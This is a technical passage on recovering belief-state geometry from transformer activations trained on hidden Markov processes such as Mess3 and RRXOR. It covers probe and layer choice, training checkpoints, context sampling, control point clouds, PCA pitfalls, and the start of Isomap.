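For Mess3, the residual stream after the last layer is the obvious place to read activations, because an affine probe can recover the beliefs there. This can fail for other processes, such as Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which emits bits in groups of three: two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. RRXOR has five hidden states, so beliefs about them lie in a four-dimensional simplex. An observer who does not know where the groups begin can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the next bit the same probability. The network's output depends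 only on that probability, so the last layer can lose the distinctions between these beliefs without making the prediction worse.

Shai and colleagues found no single layer from which a linear probe could recover the RRXOR beliefs. The probe succeeded when they joined the activations of all layers into one vector per context. Distances recovered from this joined vector closely matched the true distances (R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for next-token predictions).

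Joining layers helps a probe more than it helps an embedding method, because the probe can pick out useful directions from each layer and ignore the rest, while an embedding method has to work with the whole point cloud. Layers can also differ in scale. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, report that the average length of GPT-2's activation vectors grows more than a hundredfold across its layers. If a network trained on RRXOR behaved similarly, distances in the joined vector would mostly reflect the last layer, where the distinctions are missing. Dividing each layer's activations by one number, their overall standard deviation, prevents this.

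In one-layer networks trained on Mess3, the danger is a plausible but wrong figure: the fractal between attention and the MLP, which adds up one contribution per past token. Piotrowski and colleagues derive it from a constrained form of belief updating:

$$r = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1}\left(\frac{\pi T^{(z_{d-n})}}{\pi T^{(z_{d-n})}\mathbf{1}}\,T^{n} - \pi\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the stationary distribution, $d$ is the number of tokens so far and $z_{d-n}$ is the token $n$ steps back. Each bracket is the correction that this one token would make to the observer's belief if it were the only token seen. Attention can compute such a sum because it adds up vectors from earlier positions. It cannot easily make one token's correction depend on the others, as the full belief update does. (The paper also gives a shorter version of the formula, which for Mess3 yields the same figure at a smaller scale.)

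In the worked example ($x = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.6$), token 0 followed by token 1 gives a constrained belief of (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), while the true belief is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The difference is clearer across the whole figures. The constrained figure consists of three exact copies of itself, each shrunk to 55 per cent. Neighbouring copies overlap along a tenth of the outer triangle's side, and the central hole takes up 12 per cent of the triangle's area. In the true figure, the three pieces only touch, and the hole takes up 15 per cent. An embedding that perfectly reproduced the layer after attention would therefore show the wrong shape, and the affine score would barely reflect the error.

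The formula matches the measured figures best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually less well outside that range. At the original experiment's settings, an endless run of one token would push a coordinate to about 3.8, which is too large to be a probability. The architecture can also prevent the right figure from forming. At $x = 0.5$, the corrections must alternate in sign with each step back, but attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one attention head learned an incomplete belief figure at this setting, and that adding a second head fixed it.

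In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) measured the probe error at each layer of four-layer networks. The error fell towards the later layers and was lowest for all layers joined, although part of that advantage may come from giving the regression more inputs. Choosing a layer by its probe error uses the true beliefs, so the embedding that follows is no longer fully unsupervised. Fixing the layer in advance or reporting the results for all layers is cleaner.

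Even the best layer sometimes gives a poor fit. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on text with a planted eight-state hidden variable. The best single layer gave an R² of 0.49. The probe's top-rated state was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer. A control network with a low R² still identified the state more often than chance. Colouring an embedding by the most likely state is therefore a weak test of belief geometry, since separate patches of colour can appear without it.

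The last choice is whether to take activations from before or after the final LayerNorm. Before is the better default. The probe works about equally well in both places, but LayerNorm gives all vectors the same length before applying its learned weights. This puts them on a curved surface, so a flat triangle may come out bent.

### How long to train

Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 networks for 10 million steps each and one for 100 million, with 64 new sequences at every step. The probe error and the gap between the prediction loss and the ideal both fell roughly as a power law. In the longest run, the probe error started rising somewhere between 30 and 50 million steps, then began to level off.

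Farrugia-Roberts explains the reversal with a simple model. Let $g(n)$ be the activations after $n$ steps and $g^*$ the point they converge to, and suppose that the ideal beliefs correspond to a slightly different point, $g^* + \delta$. If the squared distance to $g^*$ shrinks as $An^{-E}$, the squared distance to the ideal is

$$\lVert g^* + \delta - g(n)\rVert^2 = An^{-E} - 2\,(g(n)-g^*)\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

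Early in training, the first term dominates and the error follows a power law. By the end, only the constant $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ remains. In between, the network can pass close to the ideal before converging elsewhere, so the error falls and then rises. The model predicted the levelling off before it appeared in the run. Its simplest version, which assumes a constant angle between $\delta$ and the remaining distance, does not fit the measured curve. The reversal was observed in only one network.

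The last checkpoint is therefore not necessarily the one with the most accurate beliefs. Choosing a checkpoint by its probe error would again use the true beliefs, whereas choosing it by its prediction loss on held-out sequences requires only tokens. Embedding several checkpoints also helps. In networks trained on five processes at once, Shai and colleagues saw the activations first collapse into fewer dimensions than the beliefs require and then spread out again. Any embedding method would perform poorly on a checkpoint from that early phase.

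Published networks were trained very differently. The founding experiment used one million updates of 64 ten-token sequences, or about 640 million tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues, whose PCA pictures are the main direct evidence for an unsupervised method, used about 15 million tokens and a different optimiser. A difference between two published figures may therefore come from training rather than the embedding method.

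### Which contexts to include, and how often

With a vocabulary of three tokens and a context length of ten, there are $3 + 9 + \dots + 3^{10} = 88{,}572$ distinct prefixes, of which 59,049 have the full length. Each position in a causal transformer receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so its activation depends only on the prefix ending there.

Duplicate activations are easy to create by accident. Running all 59,049 full sequences and recording every position gives 590,490 activations, in which each one-token prefix appears 19,683 times. Riechers and colleagues kept one activation per distinct prefix and weighted it by the probability that the process generates that prefix. Piotrowski and colleagues used all sequences up to length ten. In the five-process experiment, Shai and colleagues sampled sequences at random, so common contexts appeared more often.

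These choices produce very different clouds. For the founding experiment's settings ($x = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.85$), calculation from the Mess3 matrices gives the following values for ten-token contexts:

| Quantity | Weighted by probability | All contexts equal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one run of ten identical tokens | 2.6% | 0.0017% (1 in 59,049) |
| Contexts ending in three identical tokens | 51% | 11% |
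| Total variance of the beliefs | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Share of variance inside the three main pieces | about 20% | about 31% |

Weighting contexts by probability moves the data towards the corners. This increases the total variance, but most of the increase is between the three main pieces of the fractal. Equal weights give the interior and the finer detail a larger share. PCA, regression and autoencoders can accept weights directly, so for these methods the choice depends on which contexts should count most.

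Neighbour-based methods usually take an unweighted list of points. The simplest way to reflect the contexts' probabilities is to sample contexts from the process, but a sample of 5,000 would contain about 130 copies of each run of ten identical tokens. The 15 nearest neighbours of such a point would all be copies at zero distance, so the neighbour graph would contain clusters of copies with no outgoing links to the rest of the figure.

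Removing exact copies still leaves near-duplicates. Each seven-token ending occurs in 27 full-length contexts, whose beliefs usually differ by less than the network's precision of about 0.02. With 15 neighbours per point, the graph on the full set therefore mostly reflects small errors in the network. Using more neighbours helps in crowded regions but may also link points across real gaps where contexts are sparse.

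Near-duplicates also weaken held-out tests. A random split puts some of the 27 contexts in the training set and others in the test set, so the test points nearly duplicate training points. Keeping all contexts that share their last few tokens in the same set is safer. The choice of split matters little for a six-parameter affine fit, but more for an autoencoder that can memorise small regions.

Memory is another limit. A full matrix of distances between 88,572 points has 7.8 billion entries and takes about 63 GB in double precision. Storing each pair once halves this, and single precision halves it again. PCA avoids the problem because it needs only a 64-by-64 covariance matrix. A list of 15 neighbours per point takes a few tens of megabytes. Standard Isomap is the hardest case because it needs path lengths between all pairs.

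There is little reason to use every point. The triangle has room for only about 2,000 square cells with sides of 0.02, and the central hole leaves some of them empty, so a few thousand well-spread points show almost everything that the network's precision allows. A distance matrix for 5,000 points takes 200 MB.

Random subsampling keeps the original density, including the crowded corners. Farthest-point sampling starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from all those already chosen. It covers the figure evenly, but it favours outliers and removes the differences in density that affect some methods.

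Landmark methods keep the full set while using less memory. They embed a few chosen points, called landmarks, and then place every other point by its distances to them. With 2,000 landmarks, these distances take about 1.4 GB for all 88,572 prefixes. The landmarks determine the overall shape, so a part of the figure without landmarks can end up in the wrong place.

A sensible default for comparing methods is to take each ten-token context once, thin the set to a few thousand evenly spread points, and give every method the same points. The thinning should not use the true beliefs; it can, for example, space the points evenly in activation space. Repeating the comparison on contexts sampled from the process then shows how strongly each method depends on density.

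### Position, centring and scale

A transformer also receives the position of each token, and this information may form a pattern of its own. Song and Zhong split the activation $h_{c,t}$ for sequence $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ are the average contributions of position $t$ and sequence $c$, and the last term is the remainder. In the language models they examined, the position part formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, in roughly 8 to 13 dimensions. Its size relative to the whole centred cloud, averaged over layers, was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2 on the same web text. Mess3 networks may behave differently, because these measurements come from natural language and a network they trained on addition lacked this smoothness.

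If a position pattern is strong, an embedding may show ten copies of the triangle, one per position, or a curve with no visible triangle. Subtracting the average activation at each position removes this effect. It does not remove the beliefs, because their average over contexts, weighted by probability, is the same at every position. This average is the stationary distribution, which is what an observer believes before seeing any tokens. In Mess3, symmetry makes this true for equal weights as well. For a less symmetric HMM, the averages should weight contexts by probability.

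The sequence average $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ should stay in the activations. Mess3 states persist, so a sequence with many 0s has beliefs near one corner of the simplex for most of its length. Subtracting its average would remove part of the signal.

Subtracting averages cannot correct position effects that change the size or shape of the figure. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the token embeddings at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from their theory's prediction, and could not explain why. Those positions account for only 12 of the 88,572 prefixes but receive 20 per cent of the weight if every position counts equally. The simplest remedy is to embed only the last position. Some networks also receive a marker at the start of every sequence. Its activation is the same each time and should be left out, as it was in Shai and colleagues' five-process experiment.

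Subtracting one overall mean affects PCA but leaves all distances between points unchanged. Multiplying all activations by the same number is harmless and makes distances comparable between networks. Dividing each of the 64 coordinates by its own standard deviation is an affine map, so a flat triangle stays flat, but it changes which points are neighbours. Whitening gives every principal direction the same variance, so the direction with almost no variance that dominated the weights of Emneby and colleagues' ordinary probe would become as important as the directions that represent the beliefs.

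### A ladder of control clouds

When a method produces a bad picture from trained activations, a series of artificial point clouds, each with one added difficulty, can narrow down the cause. The clouds should all use the same contexts, weights and method settings.

| Cloud | What a failure at this step suggests |
|---|---|
| Exact beliefs | The method or its settings cannot handle the fractal's gaps or uneven density. |
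| Exact beliefs mapped affinely into 64 dimensions | The result depends on the triangle's proportions, which the map has changed. |
| The same with noise | Noise outside the triangle's plane disturbs the distances or neighbours. |
| The same with a stronger irrelevant direction | The method follows variation unrelated to beliefs, or has too few output coordinates. |
| Trained activations | The network stores beliefs in a more complicated way, or this layer or checkpoint lacks them. |
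| Untrained activations | Failure is the desired result. A good picture means that training may not explain the success. |

For the second cloud, a reverse regression, from beliefs to activations, gives a realistic map $a \approx Ab + c$ that stretches the triangle as the trained network does. A random rotation is a useful extra check because it leaves all distances unchanged, so any real change in the result points to a programming error or to randomness in the method.

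Noise affects distances more than the probe error suggests. If the noise is equally strong in all 64 directions and moves a point by about 0.02 within the triangle's plane, two contexts with the same belief would be about 0.03 apart in the plane but 0.16 apart in the full space. The triangle's sides are about 1.4 long, so the overall shape would survive, but neighbour lists would lose much of the fine detail. A trained network gives the same activation whenever it receives the same prefix, so all copies of a prefix should share one noise vector.

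Real errors are larger in some directions than in others, so a closer imitation shuffles the residuals of the reverse regression, $a - (Ab + c)$, among contexts. This preserves their size and direction but breaks their connection with the tokens. If a method succeeds on this cloud but fails on the real activations, the cause must be the way the residuals depend on context rather than the amount of noise. For example, the belief surface may be curved, or the network may also store something else.

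The irrelevant direction should have more variance than the beliefs. At the founding experiment's settings, the beliefs have a variance of about 0.25 in each of two directions, so an independent direction with a variance of 1 is enough. Two-coordinate PCA would then keep that direction and only one belief direction, and its affine score would drop to about 0.5. A third coordinate would restore the triangle. A direction with only two possible values is also worth trying, because it splits the cloud into two parallel copies of the triangle, which neighbour-based methods may place far apart. In networks trained on several independent processes, each process adds directions that are irrelevant to the others.

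If a method passes the first four clouds but fails on trained activations, a linear probe on the same points helps narrow down the cause. If the probe also fails, the likely problem is the layer or the training. If the probe succeeds, the beliefs are present but may lie on a curved surface or in directions with little variance.

Results from the untrained network need careful interpretation because its activations spread over many more dimensions than the trained network's. In the five-process experiment, accounting for 95 per cent of the variance required about 100 of the 120 dimensions before training and 11 afterwards. A two-coordinate embedding could therefore fail on the untrained network even if the activations contain information about recent tokens, so the separate control using the tokens alone is still necessary.

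We can't build the first four clouds for a language model because nobody knows the true beliefs. Levinson instead made null clusters by grouping the sparse autoencoder's units at random, with the same group sizes as the real clusters. Thirteen real clusters and three null ones passed the geometric screening. One follow-up check tested whether predictions differed more between contexts near different corners than between contexts near the same corner. All 13 real clusters passed, but so did all three null clusters, so passing this check is not convincing evidence that a cluster is real.

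## PCA: when the directions of greatest variance are the belief directions

PCA rotates the activations onto new axes and keeps only the few coordinates with the greatest variance. This map is affine, so it cannot bend a flat triangle, and it never moves two points further apart, so it cannot tear the triangle either. It fails when the coordinates it keeps leave out some of the belief directions.

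### From the covariance matrix to the components

Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the activations and $\bar a$ their mean. Their covariance matrix is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(a_i-\bar a)^\top ,$$

and the variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top S u$. To find the direction of greatest variance, we maximise this quantity while holding the length of $u$ at one. Setting the derivative of $u^\top S u - \lambda(u^\top u - 1)$ to zero gives

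$$S u = \lambda u .$$

The best direction is therefore an eigenvector of $S$, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, so it is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on. The $j$-th coordinate of an activation is $y_j = u_j^\top(a-\bar a)$. The first $k$ components account for a share $(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k)/(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)$ of the total variance, where $d$ is the length of the activation vector.

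Subtracting the mean is essential. Otherwise, the first component tends to point from the origin towards the mean activation, a direction that may be unrelated to beliefs.

### When the top two components span the belief plane

In the original experiment, Shai and colleagues found an affine relation between activations and belief states, which is enough for a linear probe to recover the belief simplex. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so it recovers the simplex only if the belief directions are also the directions of greatest variance.

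To see what PCA requires, regress the activations on the beliefs and write

$$a = Ab + c + r .$$

The residual $r$ contains everything that is not an affine function of the belief, such as position, other processes, curvature and noise. Regression makes the residual uncorrelated with the belief, so the covariance matrix splits exactly into two parts:

$$S = A\,\Sigma_b A^\top + R ,$$

where $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the beliefs and $R$ that of the residual. For a three-state HMM the first part has only two non-zero eigenvalues, $\beta_1 \ge \beta_2$, and their eigenvectors span the belief plane.

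Suppose first that the residual varies only in directions perpendicular to this plane, and let $\rho_1$ be its largest eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of $S$ are then those of the two parts, and the top two components span the belief plane exactly when

$$\beta_2 > \rho_1 .$$

For PCA to rank the belief directions first, the weaker one must have more variance than any irrelevant direction. Noise of equal strength in all directions doesn't affect this ranking because it raises every eigenvalue by the same amount.

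In the worked example ($x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.6$), the beliefs have a total variance of 0.138. Because Mess3 treats its three states alike, the variance is 0.069 in every direction of the triangle's plane. A hypothetical network stores one belief direction at three times its natural size and the other at twice its natural size, and also has one irrelevant direction. The belief directions then have variances of $9 \times 0.069 = 0.621$ and $4 \times 0.069 = 0.276$ in the activations.

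| Irrelevant direction | Its variance | Variance kept by two components | Affine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the belief plane, weak | 0.10 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Perpendicular to the belief plane, strong | 0.40 | 79% | 0.50 |
| Weak, but leaning 30° towards the weaker belief direction | 0.10 | 93% | 0.93 |

In the first row, the two belief directions have the most variance, and the plot shows a perfect triangle. In the second, the irrelevant direction has the second-most variance and the weaker belief direction has the third-most, so the plot shows the triangle edge-on, spread out along an axis unrelated to beliefs.

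In the third row, the residual is not perpendicular to the belief plane, so the second component tilts about 10° out of the plane and mixes some irrelevant variation into the projection. The affine score falls even though the two components keep more of the variance than in the first row. In all three cases, keeping a third component brings the score back to 1.

Experiments on other data show that a network can easily end up in the second row. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two independent features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one. It output both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent, and a plot of the top components showed clusters only for the easy feature. *Learned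 feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports these experiments more fully. The hard feature appeared in the third component when there was one easy feature and in the fourth when there were two. With four easy features, most of the hard feature's clusters would have been difficult to identify without labels.

The order of learning is part of the cause, since features that a network learns first tend to account for more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. If belief networks behave the same way, PCA will rank lowest the parts of a belief that take longest to learn. In a mixture of two Mess3 processes, for example, evidence about which process is active might lie several components below the first. Nobody appears to have measured this.

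### What the right plane preserves

Suppose the top two components do span the belief plane. Collect them as the columns of a matrix $U$. The embedding is then

$$y = U^\top A\,(b-\bar b) + U^\top r .$$

$U^\top A$ acts as an invertible two-by-two matrix on the plane of the triangle, so apart from the last term, the embedding is an exact affine copy of the beliefs. If the last term were zero, the errors $E_1, E_2, \dots$ at the separate levels of the fractal would all be zero.

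The residual limits how accurately the simplex can be recovered, and PCA reduces it by discarding the other 62 directions and the noise in them. Methods that start from distances in the full space don't have this advantage unless one runs PCA first.

The triangle may still be stretched, but this doesn't affect the affine score. In the example above, it is one and a half times as wide in one direction as it should be.

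Whitening removes the stretch in Mess3, but only because Mess3 is symmetric. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) describes whitening as projecting the centred data onto the top components, then rescaling each coordinate to unit variance. In the example, dividing the coordinates by $\sqrt{0.621}$ and $\sqrt{0.276}$ turns factors of 3 and 2 into a common factor of 3.8. Since the original beliefs vary equally in all directions, equalising the embedding's variance restores the equilateral triangle. For an HMM whose beliefs spread further along one direction than another, whitening would replace the network's distortion with a different one.

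Even then, the triangle's orientation is undetermined. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) point out in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that any rotation of whitened data is also white, so there are infinitely many whitening procedures. Their results differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the triangle's shape.

The order of whitening and component selection matters more. Whitening the two components after choosing them is harmless because it only changes their scale, but whitening all 64 directions first makes every eigenvalue equal to one, so PCA can't rank them. Software that divides each of the 64 original coordinates by its standard deviation before running PCA causes a milder form of this problem, since the division can change which directions have the most variance. A round cloud doesn't show that PCA chose the right plane, because whitening would make the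 failed projection in the table's second row equally round.

### PCA on networks trained on Mess3

The main direct evidence comes from Piotrowski and colleagues, whose PCA projections resemble the true belief fractal in several Mess3 settings. The comparison is by eye, since they report no affine score for these projections.

Its figures for explained variance make it unclear which components the pictures show. The table lists each component's share of the variance in the final layer and the number of components needed to reach 95 per cent.

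| Setting | First | Second | Third | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.6$ | 49% | 27% | 21% | 3 |
| $x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 96% | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| $x=0.5$, $\alpha=0.6$ | 46% | 25% | 18% | 6 |
| $x=0.5$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 65% | 21% | 11% | 3 |

The beliefs are two-dimensional in every row, so a flat triangle with a little noise would produce two large shares of variance and a remainder near zero. If the network also stored the triangle without much stretching, the two shares would be about equal. No row shows this pattern. At $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the third component has almost as much variance as the second, so a modest change in the network could swap their order.

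In the row for $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the first two components could be the two belief directions only if the network stretched the triangle almost sevenfold. It seems more likely that the first component is mostly something else and that the belief directions appear in later components. Beliefs also vary less at this setting. After one token, their squared distance from the centre is a quarter of its value at $\alpha=0.6$, so an irrelevant direction with a given variance can more easily rank above them.

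Piotrowski and colleagues mention that they slightly rotated the PCA axes in some cases to align them with directions that were meaningful in their theory. They don't specify whether they rotated the axes within the plane of the first two components, which would only change the picture's orientation, or tilted the plane to include some of the third component. Tilting the plane would give a different projection, and using the theory to choose the tilt would bring in information that an unsupervised method doesn't have.

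The variance shares also cannot show whether the figure is the right one. After attention but before the MLP, the activations form a different fractal. The first three shares there, at $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, are 46, 42 and 10 per cent, which is much closer to the shares of a flat, unstretched triangle than any found in the final layer.

These results establish that a linear projection of the final layer can show the belief fractal, but they are weaker evidence that the top two components will show it if chosen without checking the others. Saving three or four components and plotting every pair would have settled this with almost no extra work.

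### Five processes behind one token

A single Mess3 process has only one belief triangle to find. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues trained a network on tokens that each combined the outputs of five processes. Three were copies of Mess3 with the parameters of the worked example, and two were copies of Bloch Walk, a four-token process that no finite HMM can generate. An observer can still predict Bloch Walk optimally by tracking a point in a disc. There were $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combined tokens. The network received only each token's number, and nothing indicated that the token had five parts.

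A network could track these five processes jointly or separately. Each process has a three-dimensional state, so a joint description needs $3^5 = 243$ numbers. Normalisation fixes one of them, leaving 242 dimensions. Separate descriptions need only two dimensions per process, again because of normalisation, or ten in total. They lose no information because the processes are independent.

PCA can distinguish a joint representation from a factored one by counting dimensions, without recognising a shape. A joint representation would require 135 components to reach 95 per cent of the variance and a factored one would require 10, while the trained network's activations required 11.

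That gap is large, but the network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions and could not have held the joint representation at this accuracy. A larger network with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for it, is a fairer test, and its variance curve also stayed close to the factored prediction. The same pattern held when Shai and colleagues lengthened the sequences from 8 tokens to 33 and 101, and when they let each process depend on the outputs of those before it.

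A low dimension count does not guarantee that the representation is complete. Replacing a fraction of the tokens at random makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so describing them separately loses information. In another set of runs, networks trained with this noise still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They expanded only later, and expanded further when there was more noise. Applied to a checkpoint from before the expansion, PCA would give about ten dimensions even though the network had not yet learned part of what it needed.

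### Changing one process at a time

Counting 11 dimensions doesn't reveal which belong to which process. For that, Shai and colleagues used what they call a vary-one analysis:

1. Choose one process and fix the output sequences of the other four.
2. Run the network on many sequences that differ only in the chosen process, and subtract the mean activation of this group.
3. Repeat with other fixed sequences for the remaining four processes.
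4. Pool the centred activations from all groups and run PCA on them.

If the network stores the processes separately, the four fixed ones add a constant to each group. Subtracting each group's mean removes that constant, and the pooled points should span the two dimensions of the chosen process. In a joint representation, the plane in which the chosen process varies would depend on the states of the other four, so the pooled points would lie in many different planes and could span up to $2 \times 3^4 = 162$ dimensions.

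The measured counts were far closer to the separate case. At the 95 per cent threshold, the dimensions of the five processes added up to 14, while the union of all five datasets needed 12. The excess over ten seems to come from Bloch Walk, whose two copies needed up to four components each. The total would be 14 if both copies needed four and the three Mess3 processes needed two each.

The extra dimensions may come from the tokens themselves. Three equally distinct tokens form a triangle, which has two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which has three. Identifying the outputs of all five processes therefore takes $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$ dimensions, and the network's table of token vectors had about 12 non-negligible directions. The final layer may retain some information about the latest Bloch Walk token alongside the belief. If so, the extra dimensions are irrelevant variation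 that can displace a belief direction.

The small difference between 14 and 12 does not show that the five subspaces are nearly perpendicular, though Shai and colleagues treat it as evidence that they are. Two equally strong directions at 60 degrees to each other still count as two dimensions under a 95 per cent threshold, so the sum of the subspaces' dimensions can match the dimension of their union even when none of them are perpendicular.

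Their second measure addresses the angles directly. For two subspaces, it averages the squared cosines of the angles between them:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where $m$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The value is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. During training it dropped markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only when they restricted each subspace to its first two components. Those two components were also enough for a regression to recover most of each process's belief geometry. This is good evidence that the network gives each process a roughly perpendicular plane of its own, with some weaker and less orderly variation around it.

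The vary-one analysis uses PCA, but it requires the analyst to know that there are five processes, which part of each token belongs to which process, and how to generate sequences that change only one. It also requires the processes to be independent. For processes that influence each other, Shai and colleagues had to find the subspaces by regression on the true beliefs.

### Why one triangle needs components 8, 9 and 11

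Plain PCA gives a much less tidy result on a network of this kind. Levinson trained a smaller transformer on three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes with different parameters, then searched the principal components of an early layer for the view that best showed each process.

| Process | Components in the best view | Other processes clearly visible in the same view |
|---|---|---|
| Second Bloch Walk | 1, 2 | First Bloch Walk |
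| First Bloch Walk | 3, 4 | Second Bloch Walk, third Mess3 |
| Third Mess3 | 5, 6, 7 | First Bloch Walk, second Mess3 |
| First Mess3 | 8, 9, 11 | Second Mess3 |
| Second Mess3 | 9, 10, 11 | First Mess3 |

A plot of only the first two components would have shown a Bloch Walk process and no triangle. Showing the first triangle takes three components, although a triangle has only two dimensions. The other two triangles share components 9 and 11.

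The search for good views also relied on labels. The first 11 components allow 165 choices of three, and without labels there is little reason to prefer 8, 9 and 11. The labels were probably coarse too, because the caption describes the colours as each process's latest output, although the text describes them as its belief state. Separating three outputs is much easier than reproducing a fractal, so these plots are evidence of where each process appears but only weak evidence of the fine structure of its beliefs.

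Levinson interprets the overlap as entanglement, meaning that the network stores several processes along the same directions. That may be true, but PCA would produce similar pictures even if every process had its own perpendicular plane. When two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is an equally good solution, and when they are nearly equal, a tiny correlation is enough to determine the rotation.

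Take one direction from each of two processes, with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and covariance $q$ between them. PCA rotates the axes by an angle $\varphi$ that satisfies

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2q}{v_1 - v_2} .$$

If two processes have variances of 1.00 and 0.98 and a covariance of 0.01, the first component lies 22.5 degrees from the direction of the higher-variance process. About 85 per cent of its squared weight is then on that process and 15 per cent on the other. In a random sample of 5,000 contexts, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.014, so chance alone can cause this much mixing.

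The second process shifts each point of the first process's fractal by an amount that varies from context to context. Here the shifts are about 40 per cent as large as the fractal, so they blur all but its coarsest features. Identical processes are the worst case, because PCA can't use variance to separate them. More data reduces chance correlations, but it doesn't help if the two variances are equal.

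PCA can therefore find the combined space of several belief simplices without finding any one of them. Separating them requires a criterion other than variance.

### How many components to keep

The usual rule is to keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance, often 95 per cent. The rule worked well in the five-process experiment. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but report that thresholds between 90 and 99 per cent led to the same conclusions.

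For single Mess3 processes, the rule can keep the wrong number of components. Given the variance shares that Piotrowski and colleagues measured, it would keep between one and six, although the belief simplex always has two dimensions. At $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.2$ it would keep only one, which cannot show a triangle.

In a large language model, the number of components needed can be much higher. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen3-1.7B, a model trained on ordinary text, long sequences generated by HMMs that it had to infer from the sequence itself. They ran PCA on its 2,048-dimensional activations and fitted a linear probe to the top $k$ components. Across nine four-state HMMs, whose beliefs have only three dimensions, the probe's accuracy levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 components. Fewer components were enough when the tokens were informative,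 and probes with few components did worst in the middle layers. For a three-state HMM, nine components gave a good fit in early and late layers, while 243 gave a nearly perfect fit from the second layer onwards.

These results show how far the belief plane can be from the top two components, but they come from a supervised probe on a model with many other things to represent, so they don't predict what happens in a small network trained on Mess3. The leading components still affected the model's predictions. When Dai and colleagues replaced only the top eight with their values from a different sequence, the model's prediction generally shifted towards the one that fit that sequence. In the first few layers this failed for slowly changing HMMs, even though the probe already recovered the beliefs there.

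A two-dimensional plot hides this problem because nothing in it shows that a direction is missing. Contexts far apart along a discarded direction can land on top of each other. The plot's outline can also suggest the wrong number of hidden states. The beliefs of a four-state HMM lie in a tetrahedron, which projects onto a plane as either a triangle or a quadrilateral, so a clean triangle in the first two components doesn't rule out a fourth state.

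For networks like those trained on Mess3, a better way to choose components is to regress the network's output probabilities on the first ten or so. This should work because the ideal next-token probabilities are an affine function of the belief. In the example with a strong irrelevant direction, the regression would give large weights to the first and third components and almost none to the second, identifying the belief plane without using the true beliefs. This follows from the algebra but has not been tested on trained networks. The regression would also miss any belief directions that don't affect the next token's probabilities, such as those in RRXOR.

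When no such check is available, it is safer to keep too many components than too few. An extra component adds some noise, but no later step can recover a belief direction that PCA has discarded. With more components, the result may no longer fit in a two-dimensional plot, and another method is then needed to find the triangle among them.

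## Isomap: distances measured through the data

PCA measures every distance in a straight line, even across regions without data. On a rolled-up sheet, it therefore treats points on adjacent turns as close even though they are far apart along the sheet. Isomap instead uses the length of the shortest route through the data, which helps if a network stores its beliefs on a curved surface. If the surface is flat, Isomap has no advantage and can overstate distances, because its routes have to go around the holes in the fractal.

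### The algorithm

Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, introduced the method in three steps:

1. Link each activation to all others within a radius $r$, or to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Each link is as long as the straight distance between its ends.
2. Find the length $d_G(i,j)$ of the shortest path through the links between every pair of activations.
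3. Arrange the points in a few dimensions so that the straight distances between them reflect the path lengths.

The third step is classical multidimensional scaling. Let $D$ be the matrix of squared path lengths, $D_{ij} = d_G(i,j)^2$, and compute

$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2} H D H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Multiplying by $H$ on both sides is called double centring because it makes every row and every column average zero. If the path lengths were exact straight-line distances between points $y_i$ with mean zero, then $D_{ij} = \lVert y_i\rVert^2 + \lVert y_j\rVert^2 - 2\,y_i\cdot y_j$. Centring removes the first two terms, so $B_{ij} = y_i \cdot y_j$, and the eigenvectors of $B$ recover the points. If $\lambda_p$ is the $p$-th largest eigenvalue and $v_p$ its unit eigenvector, the $p$-th coordinate of point $i$ is $\sqrt{\lambda_p}$ times the $i$-th entry of $v_p$.

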